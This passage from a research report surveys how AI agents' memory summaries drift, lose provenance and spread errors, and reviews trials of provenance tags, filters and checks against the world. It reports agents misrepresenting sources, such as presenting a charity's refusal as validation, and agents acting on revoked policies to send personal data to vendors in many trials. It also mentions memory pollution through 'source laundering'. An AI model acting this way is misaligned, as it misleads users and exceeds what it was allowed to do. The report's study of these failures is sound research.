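The changes are not random. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) describes the process as gradually moving the material towards what people expect others to say. A simple formula shows why. Suppose that each person reports a mixture of the number they heard, with weight $\lambda$, and the number they would have expected anyway, $\mu$. If the original number is $x_0$, the average report after $n$ people is

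$x_n = \mu + \lambda^n (x_0 - \mu)$

If a story says that a journey took 40 minutes, everyone expects 20, and $\lambda$ is 0.8 (all invented values), the tenth person will report about 22 minutes. That is close to what everyone expected, even though each person gave the number they heard four times as much weight as their own expectation. Psychologists use such chains to measure what people expect, because the end of a long chain depends mostly on those expectations.

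*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applies the method to language models. A model receives a text and a task, and its output becomes the next model's input, for 50 rounds:

$text_{i+1} = LLM(task, text_i)$

An agent that summarises its own summaries is in a similar position, but it also receives new observations between summaries, which can correct errors in the record. Gemini's search for tea in Pokémon Blue fits the human pattern, since its summary had shifted towards what the model had learned in training. This comparison is an inference, as Google's report explains the error without mentioning serial reproduction.

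### A nickname that acquired a source

In 2011, Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, coined the word "citogenesis" for a loop that begins with an unsourced claim on Wikipedia. A writer repeats the claim without saying where it came from, and a Wikipedia editor then cites that writer as the source.

The coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, acquired a false nickname in this way:

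1. In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old American student, added to Wikipedia's article on the coati that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up as a joke and gave no source.
2. Over the next few years, the name appeared on other websites, in British newspapers and in a book from a university press.
3. The Wikipedia article came to cite a 2010 article in the *Telegraph* as evidence for the name.
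4. In May 2014, the *New Yorker* published Breves's account of how it had started. An online search had found no use of the name before his edit.

Between the third step and the fourth, a reader who checked the footnote would have found a real newspaper article that supported the claim. The only sign of a problem was that the claim had appeared on Wikipedia before the newspaper published it. Wikipedia keeps every version of a page, so anyone could have checked the dates, but they would first have needed a reason to doubt the footnote.

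Repetition doesn't make most false claims true, including the claim that the bakery's flour arrived on Thursday. A nickname is an exception because it can become true if enough people use it.

### How citations gave a medical claim authority

Scientists can make a claim seem better supported than it is, even when they cite a source for every statement. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined the claim that β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they gave for their statements about it.

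The claim rested mainly on four papers from one laboratory, two of which probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 of them. The other seven had five or fewer, in muscle samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Authors didn't mention the critical data, and nobody published an argument against it.

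Review articles also did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Four reviews by a single research group lay on 95 percent of all paths, and none contained new data on the claim.

To test whether ignoring the critical papers mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which authors who supported the claim also cited comparable evidence against it. In that simulation, five of the six critical papers ranked among the authorities.

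Greenberg also named several ways authors had distorted what they cited. Agents have made similar mistakes in cases described earlier, though matching those cases with his terms is an inference.

| Distortion | Example from the medical papers | Similar case with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias: ignoring evidence against a claim | Six critical papers received 6 percent of citations | Agents usually failed to act on contrary evidence in their own history |
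| Amplification: citing papers that have no data | Reviews spread the claim without testing it | Shared-memory software counted a reworded copy as a second source |
| Citation diversion: changing what a source means | Authors cited a paper as confirmation, though it found no β amyloid in three of five patients | Agents presented a charity's refusal as validation |
| Citation transmutation: turning a hypothesis into a fact | Authors cited "may represent early changes" as proof that the protein appears first | Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat fact |
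| Dead end citation: citing a source that doesn't address the claim | Nine of 37 citations about the timing of the protein led to papers that didn't discuss it | An empty file appeared to confirm a list of 93 contacts |

Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true. Much of the analysis depends on his own reading of the papers, though a colleague checked 17 percent of them. He also studied only one claim, which isn't enough to show how common the problem is.

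Other researchers have since found the same pattern elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies on surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs, in which a paper questioning the benefit received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* followed claims about food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents and counted the citation paths that ended in a document that either gave no citation or didn't make the claim. The same check would work on an agent's notes if each note recorded which earlier text it came from.

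### Copied text in patient records

Hospital notes are probably the closest human equivalent to an agent's memory file. A doctor may write one every day for the same patient, usually with the previous day's note on screen, and colleagues on the next shift rely on the new note.

In 2017, Michael Wang, Raman Khanna and Nader Najafi reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on 23,630 such notes by 460 clinicians at a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco. The hospital's software showed how each piece of text had entered a note. In a typical note, staff had typed 18 percent of the text, copied 46 percent from elsewhere, and imported 36 percent from other parts of the record, such as test results.

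These figures measure how much text was copied, not how much of it was wrong. Much of a patient's history stays the same from one day to the next, and copying it exactly is safer than retyping it. The danger is that a reader can't tell which sentences the doctor checked that day. If Monday's note lists a drug and the patient stops taking it on Tuesday, copying that line into Wednesday's note makes it look like a new observation.

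In serial reproduction, the wording changes at every step, whereas a sentence copied in a patient's record can stay the same while the patient's condition changes. A line in an agent's memory file can become outdated in the same way. Staff have the patient in front of them and can ask. An agent can often check too, but it may first have to decide to run a tool or send an email.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

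Several groups of researchers who study agents draw directly on the psychology of memory. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that storing an agent's history as undifferentiated text leads to "source-monitoring errors". The paper bases its memory design on the 1993 account, particularly the distinction between what someone observed and what they inferred. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "source laundering" for a process in which an agent reads a claim online, saves it without its source and later presents it as its own knowledge. The paper compares this with the sleeper effect, in which a message from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive as people forget where they heard it.

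The comparison is weaker once an agent has only a summary. A person who has forgotten the source of a memory may still remember a voice or a room, and can use it to make an informed guess about the source. After compaction, an agent may have only a sentence. Kwon points out that when the source of an early conclusion is gone, the agent can't derive the conclusion again or correct it. Its main remaining clue is the wording, which is why a surviving "probably" can matter. The contrast with human memory is an inference, but it suggests that better judgment alone won't solve the problem, because the evidence needed for a judgment may be missing from the model's input.

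Agents have an advantage over people, however, because software can keep their raw logs exactly. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that people reconstruct the past each time they remember it, whereas most agent memory systems retrieve stored text word for word. Its conclusion that agents have an accurate record of the past and lack the human capacity for distortion is true of raw logs, but not of summaries and lessons, which models write and rewrite. The household agent's advice about desk lamps, for example, lost its condition through repeated revision.

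It might be fairer to compare agents' records with people's documents. Wikipedia's edit history and a hospital's old notes are exact too, but errors still spread because few readers look at these records. *Eywa* (2026) describes an agent memory that keeps the original evidence unchanged and separate from the beliefs a model derives from it. This design makes it possible to check the beliefs against the evidence, but someone or something still has to do the checking.

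In citogenesis, one person normally makes a claim, another repeats it, and a third cites the repetition. A single agent can do all three in different sessions, as the bakery's agent did between Monday and Wednesday. This is also an inference, and the difference between people and agents is one of degree, because a doctor can copy their own notes for a week, and a single research group wrote the reviews that carried most of the support for the muscle-disease claim. But a group of people is more likely to include someone with separate knowledge, such as the independent laboratories that found almost no affected fibres. Later sessions of one agent usually run on the same model and may have no information beyond the notes.

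Greenberg suggests that scientists may repeat an accepted claim partly because doing so helps them publish and win grants, whereas an agent may repeat its own note simply because the note is in its input. Measures that change scientists' incentives, such as rewarding the publication of negative results, therefore have no obvious equivalent for agents.

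## Trials of recording where a statement came from

In the invented bakery example, the note about the flour would probably have done no harm if the delivery date had been marked as a guess. Several research groups have built software that stores this kind of provenance with an agent's records, or uses it to decide which records to keep, and have tested whether the agents then make fewer mistakes.

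### What a provenance record can hold

The simplest tag records whether the agent saw a statement in a tool's output, heard it from a user, inferred it, or copied it from an earlier summary. A tag can also hold the time of writing and a link to the relevant part of the raw log. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) also calls for records to show how long a statement stays valid, whether anything conflicts with it, and what it later influenced.

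Before tagging, the bakery's note reads, "Flour: delivery confirmed for Thursday." With tags, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | The flour will probably arrive on Thursday |
| How the agent knows | Inference from the last two orders |
| What the supplier wrote | The order "will go out this week" |
| Time of writing | Monday |
| Source | Links to the supplier's message and the two earlier deliveries |
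| Last check with the supplier | None |
| Later uses | Butter order, Tuesday |

On Tuesday, the agent could see that nobody had confirmed the date. If the date turned out to be wrong, the agent could use the last row to find the butter order.

Jin and colleagues required such links in MemIR, their memory design based on the psychology of source monitoring. MemIR separately stores word-for-word passages, search cues such as names and dates, and claims. Every claim must link to at least one passage, and only claims count as facts. If the retrieved claims don't answer a question, the model is instructed to reply that the evidence is insufficient.

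On a test with 400 questions about 20 long conversations, MemIR scored an average of 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the best rival. On questions where the right response was to abstain, it scored 37.5, compared with 25.0 for the best rival. But on another test, it scored 70.2 on questions that required several facts, while one rival scored 74.8. These tests compared whole systems, which also differ in how they search for and select records.

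Requiring a claim to link to a passage guarantees that the passage exists, but the claim may still not follow from it. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves, for a different memory design, that every source stays retrievable as the memory changes, and notes that this holds whether or not the generated summaries are true.

### A filter for entries without a source

Min and Chen, who traced the AppWorld failures described earlier, used provenance to delete entries instead of labelling them. Their filter runs after every compaction:

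1. The model writes its usual summary, and the software splits it into entries, one per bullet point.
2. For each entry, a keyword search finds the most relevant passages in the apps' recent outputs. The software pools these passages.
3. Jev, the model that returns probabilities, receives the entries, the passages, the task, the latest step and the previous summary. It estimates how likely each entry is to contain information from an app's output or the previous summary, and not only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task.
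4. The software deletes every entry that scores below 50 percent and leaves the others unchanged.
5. The agent continues from the shortened summary, which serves as the previous summary when the process repeats.

The researchers tested the filter on 168 AppWorld tasks and on 95 tasks from OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets and email. Each of two models attempted every task three times. The context windows were again tiny, at 4,096 tokens for AppWorld and 2,048 for OfficeBench. In the table, the first figure is the average success rate, and the one in brackets is the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs.

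| History the agent received | AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.1% (78.6%) | 85.3% (73.8%) | 82.1% (75.8%) | 82.1% (72.6%) |
| Recent history only | 53.2% (45.2%) | 62.7% (45.2%) | 62.1% (54.7%) | 68.8% (55.8%) |
| Summaries | 76.8% (64.3%) | 74.8% (55.4%) | 78.9% (68.4%) | 84.2% (74.7%) |
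| Summaries with the filter | 82.1% (73.2%) | 78.0% (62.5%) | 80.0% (73.7%) | 83.2% (76.8%) |

With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the agent's success was 7.3 points lower with summaries than with the full history, and the filter recovered 5.3 of those points. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose in every setting, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The evidence from AppWorld is stronger than that from OfficeBench, because the 2.1-point gain on OfficeBench amounts to two tasks and average success fell by a point in the same setting.

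Shorter summaries might have helped even if the software had deleted entries at random. Min and Chen didn't test random deletion, but they replaced Jev with the model that wrote the summaries. That model deleted a similar share of entries, yet in three of the four settings the agent became less reliable than with no filter, so it matters which entries the software deletes. The summarising model was also less consistent than Jev. When the researchers repeated the same requests five times, it changed its answer on 8.6 percent of entries, compared with 2.1 percent for Jev.

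The filter mainly removes plans. It kept at least 92.8 percent of exact identifiers, but between 28.5 and 64.9 percent of to-dos and at most 12.8 percent of pending requests. It can't be working by removing mostly false entries, since entries without a source were correct almost as often as the rest. Both benchmarks give the agent a single instruction that stays in its input after compaction, so the agent can reread it and make a new plan. Deleting a good plan therefore does little harm compared with keeping a bad one, which can ruin the task.

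This happened in the habit-log task, where the summary told the agent to leave out meditation instead of recording it as "no". Jev gave the corresponding entry a score of 15 percent, the software deleted it, and the agent succeeded in all three runs. But this mechanism explains only some of the gains. Ten AppWorld tasks went from at least two failures to three successes with the filter, and Min and Chen traced the original failures to an unsupported entry in only four.

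### What the filter wrongly removes and keeps

In one AppWorld task, the agent had to text only people who had just registered, but the filter deleted this restriction from the summary. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered it from the task instruction, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed two of its three runs.

The risk is greater when a user gives instructions during the work. The filter doesn't treat earlier user messages as a source, so it could delete a rule such as "never order perishables without asking me" once the message containing it has dropped out of the input. Min and Chen haven't tested longer conversations, but they acknowledge that user messages would need to count as a source there. As it stands, the filter could worsen the loss of side constraints that the compaction experiments found.

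The filter can also keep a false entry that has passed once, because the previous summary counts as a source. The filter deleted 29.9 to 39.6 percent of entries at the first compaction and 8.8 to 17.7 percent at later ones. Some decline is expected because the remaining entries have already passed a check, but the lower rate means that later checks do little to correct a mistake made in the first.

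Jev's question also fails to filter out entries that mix a real observation with a wrong conclusion. For example, the mill in "The mill has confirmed Thursday" is a real supplier with a real order. In Min and Chen's earlier analysis, agents followed 4 supported entries and failed. A filter based on sources would have kept those entries too.

### Summaries linked to the raw log

Software can give the agent a way to check a doubtful record instead of deleting it. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TierMem that stores the raw log in unchangeable pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to the pages it came from. When a question arrives, a small model called the router reads the relevant summaries and decides whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages and, if necessary, searches the rest of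 the log.

The researchers tested TierMem on LoCoMo, a set of 1,540 questions about long conversations:

| Method | Correct answers | Input tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 1.2 seconds |
| Router, without links | 83.6% | 3,832 | 6.3 seconds |
| Router, with links | 85.1% | 3,980 | 6.8 seconds |
| Raw log for every question | 87.3% | 7,398 | 17.2 seconds |

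Most of the improvement came from having a log to search. The links added 1.5 points overall, and 4.2 points on the questions where the system opened the log. Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem used 54.1 percent fewer input tokens than reading the log every time, but this leaves out the router's input. The reduction is about 46 percent when that is included.

On LongMemEval, another test of long conversations, summaries alone scored 67.8 percent, the router 75.2 and the raw log 80.8. The router recovered a little more than half of the loss from summarizing, compared with about four fifths on LoCoMo.

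In one analysis of the LoCoMo questions answered incorrectly from summaries alone, the router relied on an insufficient summary in 96 of 378 cases. Another analysis in the same paper gives 148 of 431, so the rate was roughly 25% to 34%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to superficial matches, in which the summary is on the right subject but lacks the necessary detail, for example because "Sweden" has become "her home country".

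This design is better suited to catching omissions than false records. The router sees only the question and the summaries, so it may detect that a date is missing but has little basis for detecting that one is wrong. If someone asked when the flour would arrive, "confirmed for Thursday" would look like a complete answer, and the supplier's message would stay unopened.

### Lessons linked to the runs behind them

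In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to open a note's source. Their system, WikiTrace, stores up to three short lessons from each past run. Each lesson records a piece of advice, when to use it, which run it came from and how that run turned out. It also links to a written account of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the raw log. The software never merges or rewrites lessons, which avoids the damage that repeated consolidation caused in earlier experiments.

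At the start of a task, the agent receives all the lessons. Its prompt includes instructions to open the source file when a lesson lacks a needed detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails. A control agent received the same lessons without the source files or these instructions.

The researchers ran three trials on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked lessons. Linked lessons did better than lessons alone on all eight sets but cost about 17 percent more per task. With GLM-5.3-flash, tested on three sets, linked lessons scored 1.8 points higher than lessons alone, a gain not much larger than the variation between trials.

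In Lee and colleagues' tests on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5 percent with lessons alone and 4.5 percent with linked lessons. Memory didn't necessarily cause those failures, since the agent failed 9.7 percent of the same tasks when the researchers reran it without memory. A model judge's review of individual failures gives more direct evidence. Among tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, the judge attributed 26 failures to wrong or misapplied lessons in the control and 13 with WikiTrace.

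In a task based on *Minecraft* crafting, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with links opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. The control followed the wrong lesson and failed.

Links seem most useful once something has gone wrong. The agent outscored the control by 10.4 points when an obstacle or a doubt led it to open a source, but by only 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The bakery agent would have met no obstacle on Tuesday, because the dairy accepted its order.

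Some of the benefit may come from the instructions rather than the links. Even in runs where the agent opened no source, it outscored the control and reported using 19 to 28 percent fewer lessons. Being told when a lesson might be unreliable may have made it more selective. Separating the two effects would require a control that received similar warnings but no source files.

### Records that don't follow from their sources

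All these methods depend on someone or something judging whether a source supports a record. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 records that language models had written from two sets of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem. Each record cited the passages it was based on. Liu and Zhao compared each record with those passages, then compared it again after adding up to 12 passages from earlier in the conversation.

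The cited passages were not enough to support 42.5 percent of the LoCoMo records and 51.0 percent of the HaluMem records. But the wider history supported about 60 percent of these records, so an inadequate citation is weak evidence that a record is wrong. The rest, between 17 and 21 percent of all records, remained unsupported. Models made these judgments, and human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of those they checked.

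Some unsupported records combined true facts into a claim that did not follow from them. In one HaluMem conversation, Sharon Brown hopes to open a sports academy, and a separate passage describes her social network as supportive. The record states that she is actively building the academy with that network's support. Neither passage shows that she has started or that anyone is helping her.

Liu and Zhao then had three models decide which of the 391 records with a clear status to admit to the memory. Of these records, 313 had support and 78 didn't. The models judged from the cited passages alone, from the wider history, or from the wider history while checking each part of the claim and the links between the parts.

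| Checking model | Evidence and method | Unsupported records admitted | Supported records admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| | Wider history, part by part | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| | Wider history, part by part | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% |
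| | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| | Wider history, part by part | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Every model admitted more than half of the unsupported records with every method. Giving Gemma and Llama more history helped them keep supported records but also made them admit more unsupported ones. Checking part by part helped Gemma most and hardly changed Llama's results.

A controlled test suggests why. Liu and Zhao wrote records that made an unsupported connection between plausible facts, and they scattered those facts across the conversation. The checkers accepted 65 to 88 percent of these records, but at most 10 percent when irrelevant passages replaced the plausible facts. They apparently checked that the facts were present but not whether the conversation supported the connection between them.

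Stricter checking can also exclude true records. When the researchers asked the models to verify four more details, all of them true, Gemma's admission rate for supported records fell from 93.3 to 2.6 percent and Llama's from 97.4 to 35.5 percent, while Qwen's barely changed. A developer who adds checks to keep false records out of a memory could therefore lose most of the true ones.

Distorted and missing records are both harmful when a later question depends on the record. Compared with a correct record, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one by 93 to nearly 100. Both increases are too close to the maximum to show which is worse.

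### What a tag needs in order to help

A provenance tag helps only if it is correct, survives rewriting and changes what the agent does. Scrambled source labels helped little in the copying loop described earlier, and the tags that real memory systems write can also be wrong. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, studied tags that mark a record as active, superseded, retracted or expired. For example, if a user plans a hike and then cancels it, the plan should be tagged "retracted".

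Models read an overview of a memory store that listed the number of records in each state and the topic names, then judged whether the store held something they should no longer use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.73 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.82 when the overview was accurate. They scored 0.60 and 0.71 when the overview came from one memory system's own tags. The score of a simple program that compared the question with the topic names fell by a similar amount, which suggests the tags were the problem. The stores were synthetic, and the researchers didn't test whether better judgments led to better answers.

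Rewriting can remove even a correct tag. According to *Always-On Agents*, provenance is usually the first thing that consolidation destroys, because it merges many statements that have sources into one that has none. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes this happening in working software. When the software merged lessons, it copied only a fixed list of fields, so it silently dropped the count of past cases supporting each lesson and a tag that another team relied on. The developers now compare the total support before and after each merge, and an automated test checks that none is lost. If the model leaves a lesson out of a merge, the software keeps that lesson word for word.

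Provenance is harder to protect when it is expressed only in a sentence's wording. In Liu and Zhao's study, models repeatedly rewrote records and sometimes changed an event's status, for example from planned to completed. By the fourth round, the share of records with such errors rose from 15.8 to 78.1 percent with Gemma and from 12.0 to 92.6 percent with Qwen. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase. If provenance were stored in a separate field that software copies exactly, it would at least not depend on the model's choice of words.

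A tag can also reach the agent intact but have no effect, as the uneven results with "unverified" labels showed. *HabitusMem* (2026) similarly reports that, in a memory of users' preferences, an explicit status field made a restriction available to the agent but didn't guarantee that the agent obeyed it. Labels that state what a record may authorise have worked better. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), storing such a label with each record eliminated the unauthorised actions in the test by Zhan and colleagues.

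Software can also enforce a tag, rather than relying on the model to notice it and decide what to do. *Always-On Agents* describes a system called MemLineage that tracks which records derive from which others and refuses any action that traces back to an outside source. But a supplier's email is an outside source, so a strict version of this rule would stop the bakery's agent from acting even on a genuine confirmation.

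## Trials of checking records against the world

Reconciliation needs a source the agent did not write, such as a file, a database, a test result or a supplier's reply. A provenance tag can show that the bakery's Thursday delivery date was a guess, but the agent has to ask the mill to find out when the flour will arrive.

### When to check, and against what

Checking a record when it is written usually takes the least work, and early verification worked best in the copying experiments, but it can't catch a record that becomes outdated later. Checking a record when the agent reads it, just before acting, can also catch outdated records but adds work every time the record is used. A scheduled check, such as comparing all open orders with the suppliers' systems each night, finds outdated records that nobody is reading, though a record can still go wrong between checks.

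At the invented bakery, a check on Tuesday would have gone like this:

1. Before ordering butter, the agent identifies the record the order depends on, which is the flour date.
2. It emails the mill, since its own notes can't settle the question.
3. The mill replies that the flour leaves on Friday and arrives the following Tuesday.
4. The agent corrects the note, keeps the old date as history, and looks for other records that relied on it.

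*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research agents, ranks formal proofs highest among sources of evidence, followed by tests that run code and by physical experiments. Human judgment, weak signals and a model's opinion come last. The survey cites a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

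### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Ordinary compaction stops the agent while a model writes the summary. Chen and colleagues, who collected the traces about Tom and Tom Thumb, built a system called Slipstream that lets the agent keep working in the meantime:

1. When the history reaches a set length, a model starts summarising it, and the agent continues from the full history.
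2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually completed two to four more steps.
3. A judge, by default the same model, compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints the agent has just relied on, and whether it supports the same plan.
4. If the judge scores the summary at 7 out of 10 or higher, the software adopts it and adds the new steps. Otherwise, the software first repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

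In the search for a shared first name, an agent with the full history would have kept verifying Tom, and the judge could have noticed that the summary didn't mention him.

The researchers compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Accuracy was higher with Slipstream in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and compaction length, by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on coding and 1.3 to 4.6 on web search. The BrowseComp percentages are consistent with a set of 150 tasks, in which case the smallest gain would be two tasks. Average time per task fell by 11 to 40 percent because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries.

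The judge seems to have produced the accuracy gains. In coding tests with Qwen3.5-9B, when the researchers ran compaction in parallel without a judge, most of the time saving remained but accuracy was close to that of ordinary compaction. Judges with only 2 or 3 billion parameters kept most of the gain. But the coding agents compacted at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, far earlier than most working agents do.

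Slipstream can only detect a problem that affects the next few steps. On the coding tasks, about 12 percent of the errors the researchers traced first appeared after those steps. A missing rule against sending emails would probably go unnoticed if the agent spent those steps reading files.

The method also checks the summary against the agent's history, not against the world. If the history contains the note "delivery confirmed for Thursday", the agent will plan around Thursday, and the judge will approve a summary with the same date, whether or not the date is right. The method might have caught the error in the killed-process case, but only if the agent had opened the output file within those few steps.

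### Asking a model again

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, tested a check at writing that relies entirely on a model's judgment. Before saving a fact, the software asks a model $K$ times how well the available text supports it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the scores:

$\hat{p} = \dfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$

It saves the fact if the average is at least 0.7. The recommended setting is five questions per fact, which takes about a third of a second.

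The researchers gave the software equal numbers of true and false facts. On short invented texts, it saved all the true facts, and 1.2 percent of the facts it saved were false. With the main model, Qwen2.5-32B, 34.1 percent of the saved facts were false on one set of long conversations and 36.7 percent on another. Combined with the shares of true facts saved, these figures imply that the software saved about 30 percent of the false facts in the first set and 54 percent in the second. It also rejected 42 percent of the true facts in the first set.

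Even on the short texts, asking ten times instead of once raised the share of correct facts by only one or two percentage points, and for some models not at all. A model that misreads a text tends to misread it each time, so five of its answers are much weaker evidence than five separate sources.

In the conversation tests, the software compared each new fact with the agent's memory, where the researchers had already placed the correct version. If the memory had held the false version, the software would presumably have rejected the truth, as happened with the consistency gate that protected false majorities. Zhang and Li warn that consistency is only a stand-in for correctness.

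### Comparing several attempts before saving a lesson

An agent can also draw a false lesson from accurate evidence. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the booking system rejects the payment, the agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order. It saves advice to reorder them and try again, which still includes the forbidden payment.

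The execute-distill-verify method has two different models attempt each task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes up to three lessons. The first two models then review each lesson separately, and the software saves it only if both approve.

The reviewers see the task's rules and its tools' responses, so they have some evidence from outside the models. But they never rerun the task to test whether a lesson works, and the two may share a misconception from their own attempts. The method therefore falls between a check against the world and a second opinion.

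On three kinds of customer-service task, an agent using these lessons succeeded on an average of 85.1 percent of tasks not used to write them, compared with 81.1 percent with the best rival method and 76.4 percent without memory. The review accounts for only part of the improvement. In a separate retail test on tasks the agent had learned from, it succeeded on 87.1 percent without the review and 88.6 percent with it. Building the memory used 85 percent more tokens than having one agent reflect on one attempt.

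People judged 80 percent of the proposed retail lessons to be correct. After both models reviewed the lessons, 96.5 percent of those that remained were correct. The review removed 88 percent of the incorrect lessons and 18 percent of the correct ones.

The researchers also measured the harm done by a false lesson. They chose cases in which the agent would normally retrieve one, then kept it, removed it or corrected it:

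| Lesson | Agent repeated the error | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| False | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The success rate was 25 points lower with the false lesson, and 10 points lower with no lesson, than with the corrected lesson. Each figure comes from 60 runs, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how many different tasks these covered. They also chose the cases because the lesson was false and relevant.

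### Memories that no longer hold

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice that a memory has become outdated when later remarks imply it without saying so. In one of their examples, a user says that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The benchmark has 400 such cases, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and three questions about each:

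- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bike they ride every day;
- an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as a commuting plan for this week.

The table averages results for changes to the remembered fact itself and changes that affect it indirectly. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, both tested with GPT-4o mini.

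| Model or memory system | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it went along with most requests that assumed the fact was still true. An agent that reads "delivery confirmed for Thursday" and plans the butter order is in a similar position, because nobody has asked it whether the date is still correct.

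LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5 percent of the requests with a false assumption, but the model still failed 99 percent of those. When new information arrived, the old record was among LightMem's three closest matches in 60.5 percent of cases, but the system judged that only 3.3 percent of these old records needed updating.

When new information arrives, CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, uses a model to find older records that it might affect, including ones on other subjects. The model marks each record as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain, and the agent relies only on the current ones when answering. This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, but the score for ordinary requests reached only 37.5 percent. The researchers also designed the benchmark, so the prototype needs testing elsewhere.

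Some of the expected conclusions are also debatable. In one example, a user who had lived in Portland finds a desert scorpion in their boot, and the benchmark's expected answer is that this proves they have moved. The user might just be on holiday, so an assistant would do better to ask than to rewrite its memory.

### Revoking contradicted entries

Once an agent detects that a record is outdated, its software can delete the record, mark it as revoked or add the new one beside it. Keeping the old record lets people check later what information the agent had at the time, but the agent may retrieve the old record again.

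In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy that allowed something harmful and a newer one that forbade it. One old policy let staff send personal information to outside vendors. Nine models then made decisions in nine such situations.

Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, returned the revoked policy in its default configuration, and so did Mem0 after the researchers turned off its normal filter. Both ranked the revoked policy above the current one every time. Agents took the harmful action in 43.1 percent of 1,620 trials. When the software removed revoked records from the search results, they never took it. Telling agents to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2 percent, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated.

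Comparing the two versions of Mem0 is close to comparing a store that only adds records with one that revokes them. The versions had identical data and differed only in the filter. Turning the filter off changed the outcome from safe to unsafe in 39 of 81 combinations of model and situation, and never from unsafe to safe. But the agents saw neither dates nor status marks, so a store that kept every record and displayed its date might do better than the unfiltered version.

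A filter also depends on records being marked correctly. In those trials, the researchers had marked the old policies themselves. When they instead supplied ordinary text describing the change, Zep recorded the revocation in six of nine situations and Graphiti in four. Mem0, LangMem and a fifth system, cognee, did not record it in any.

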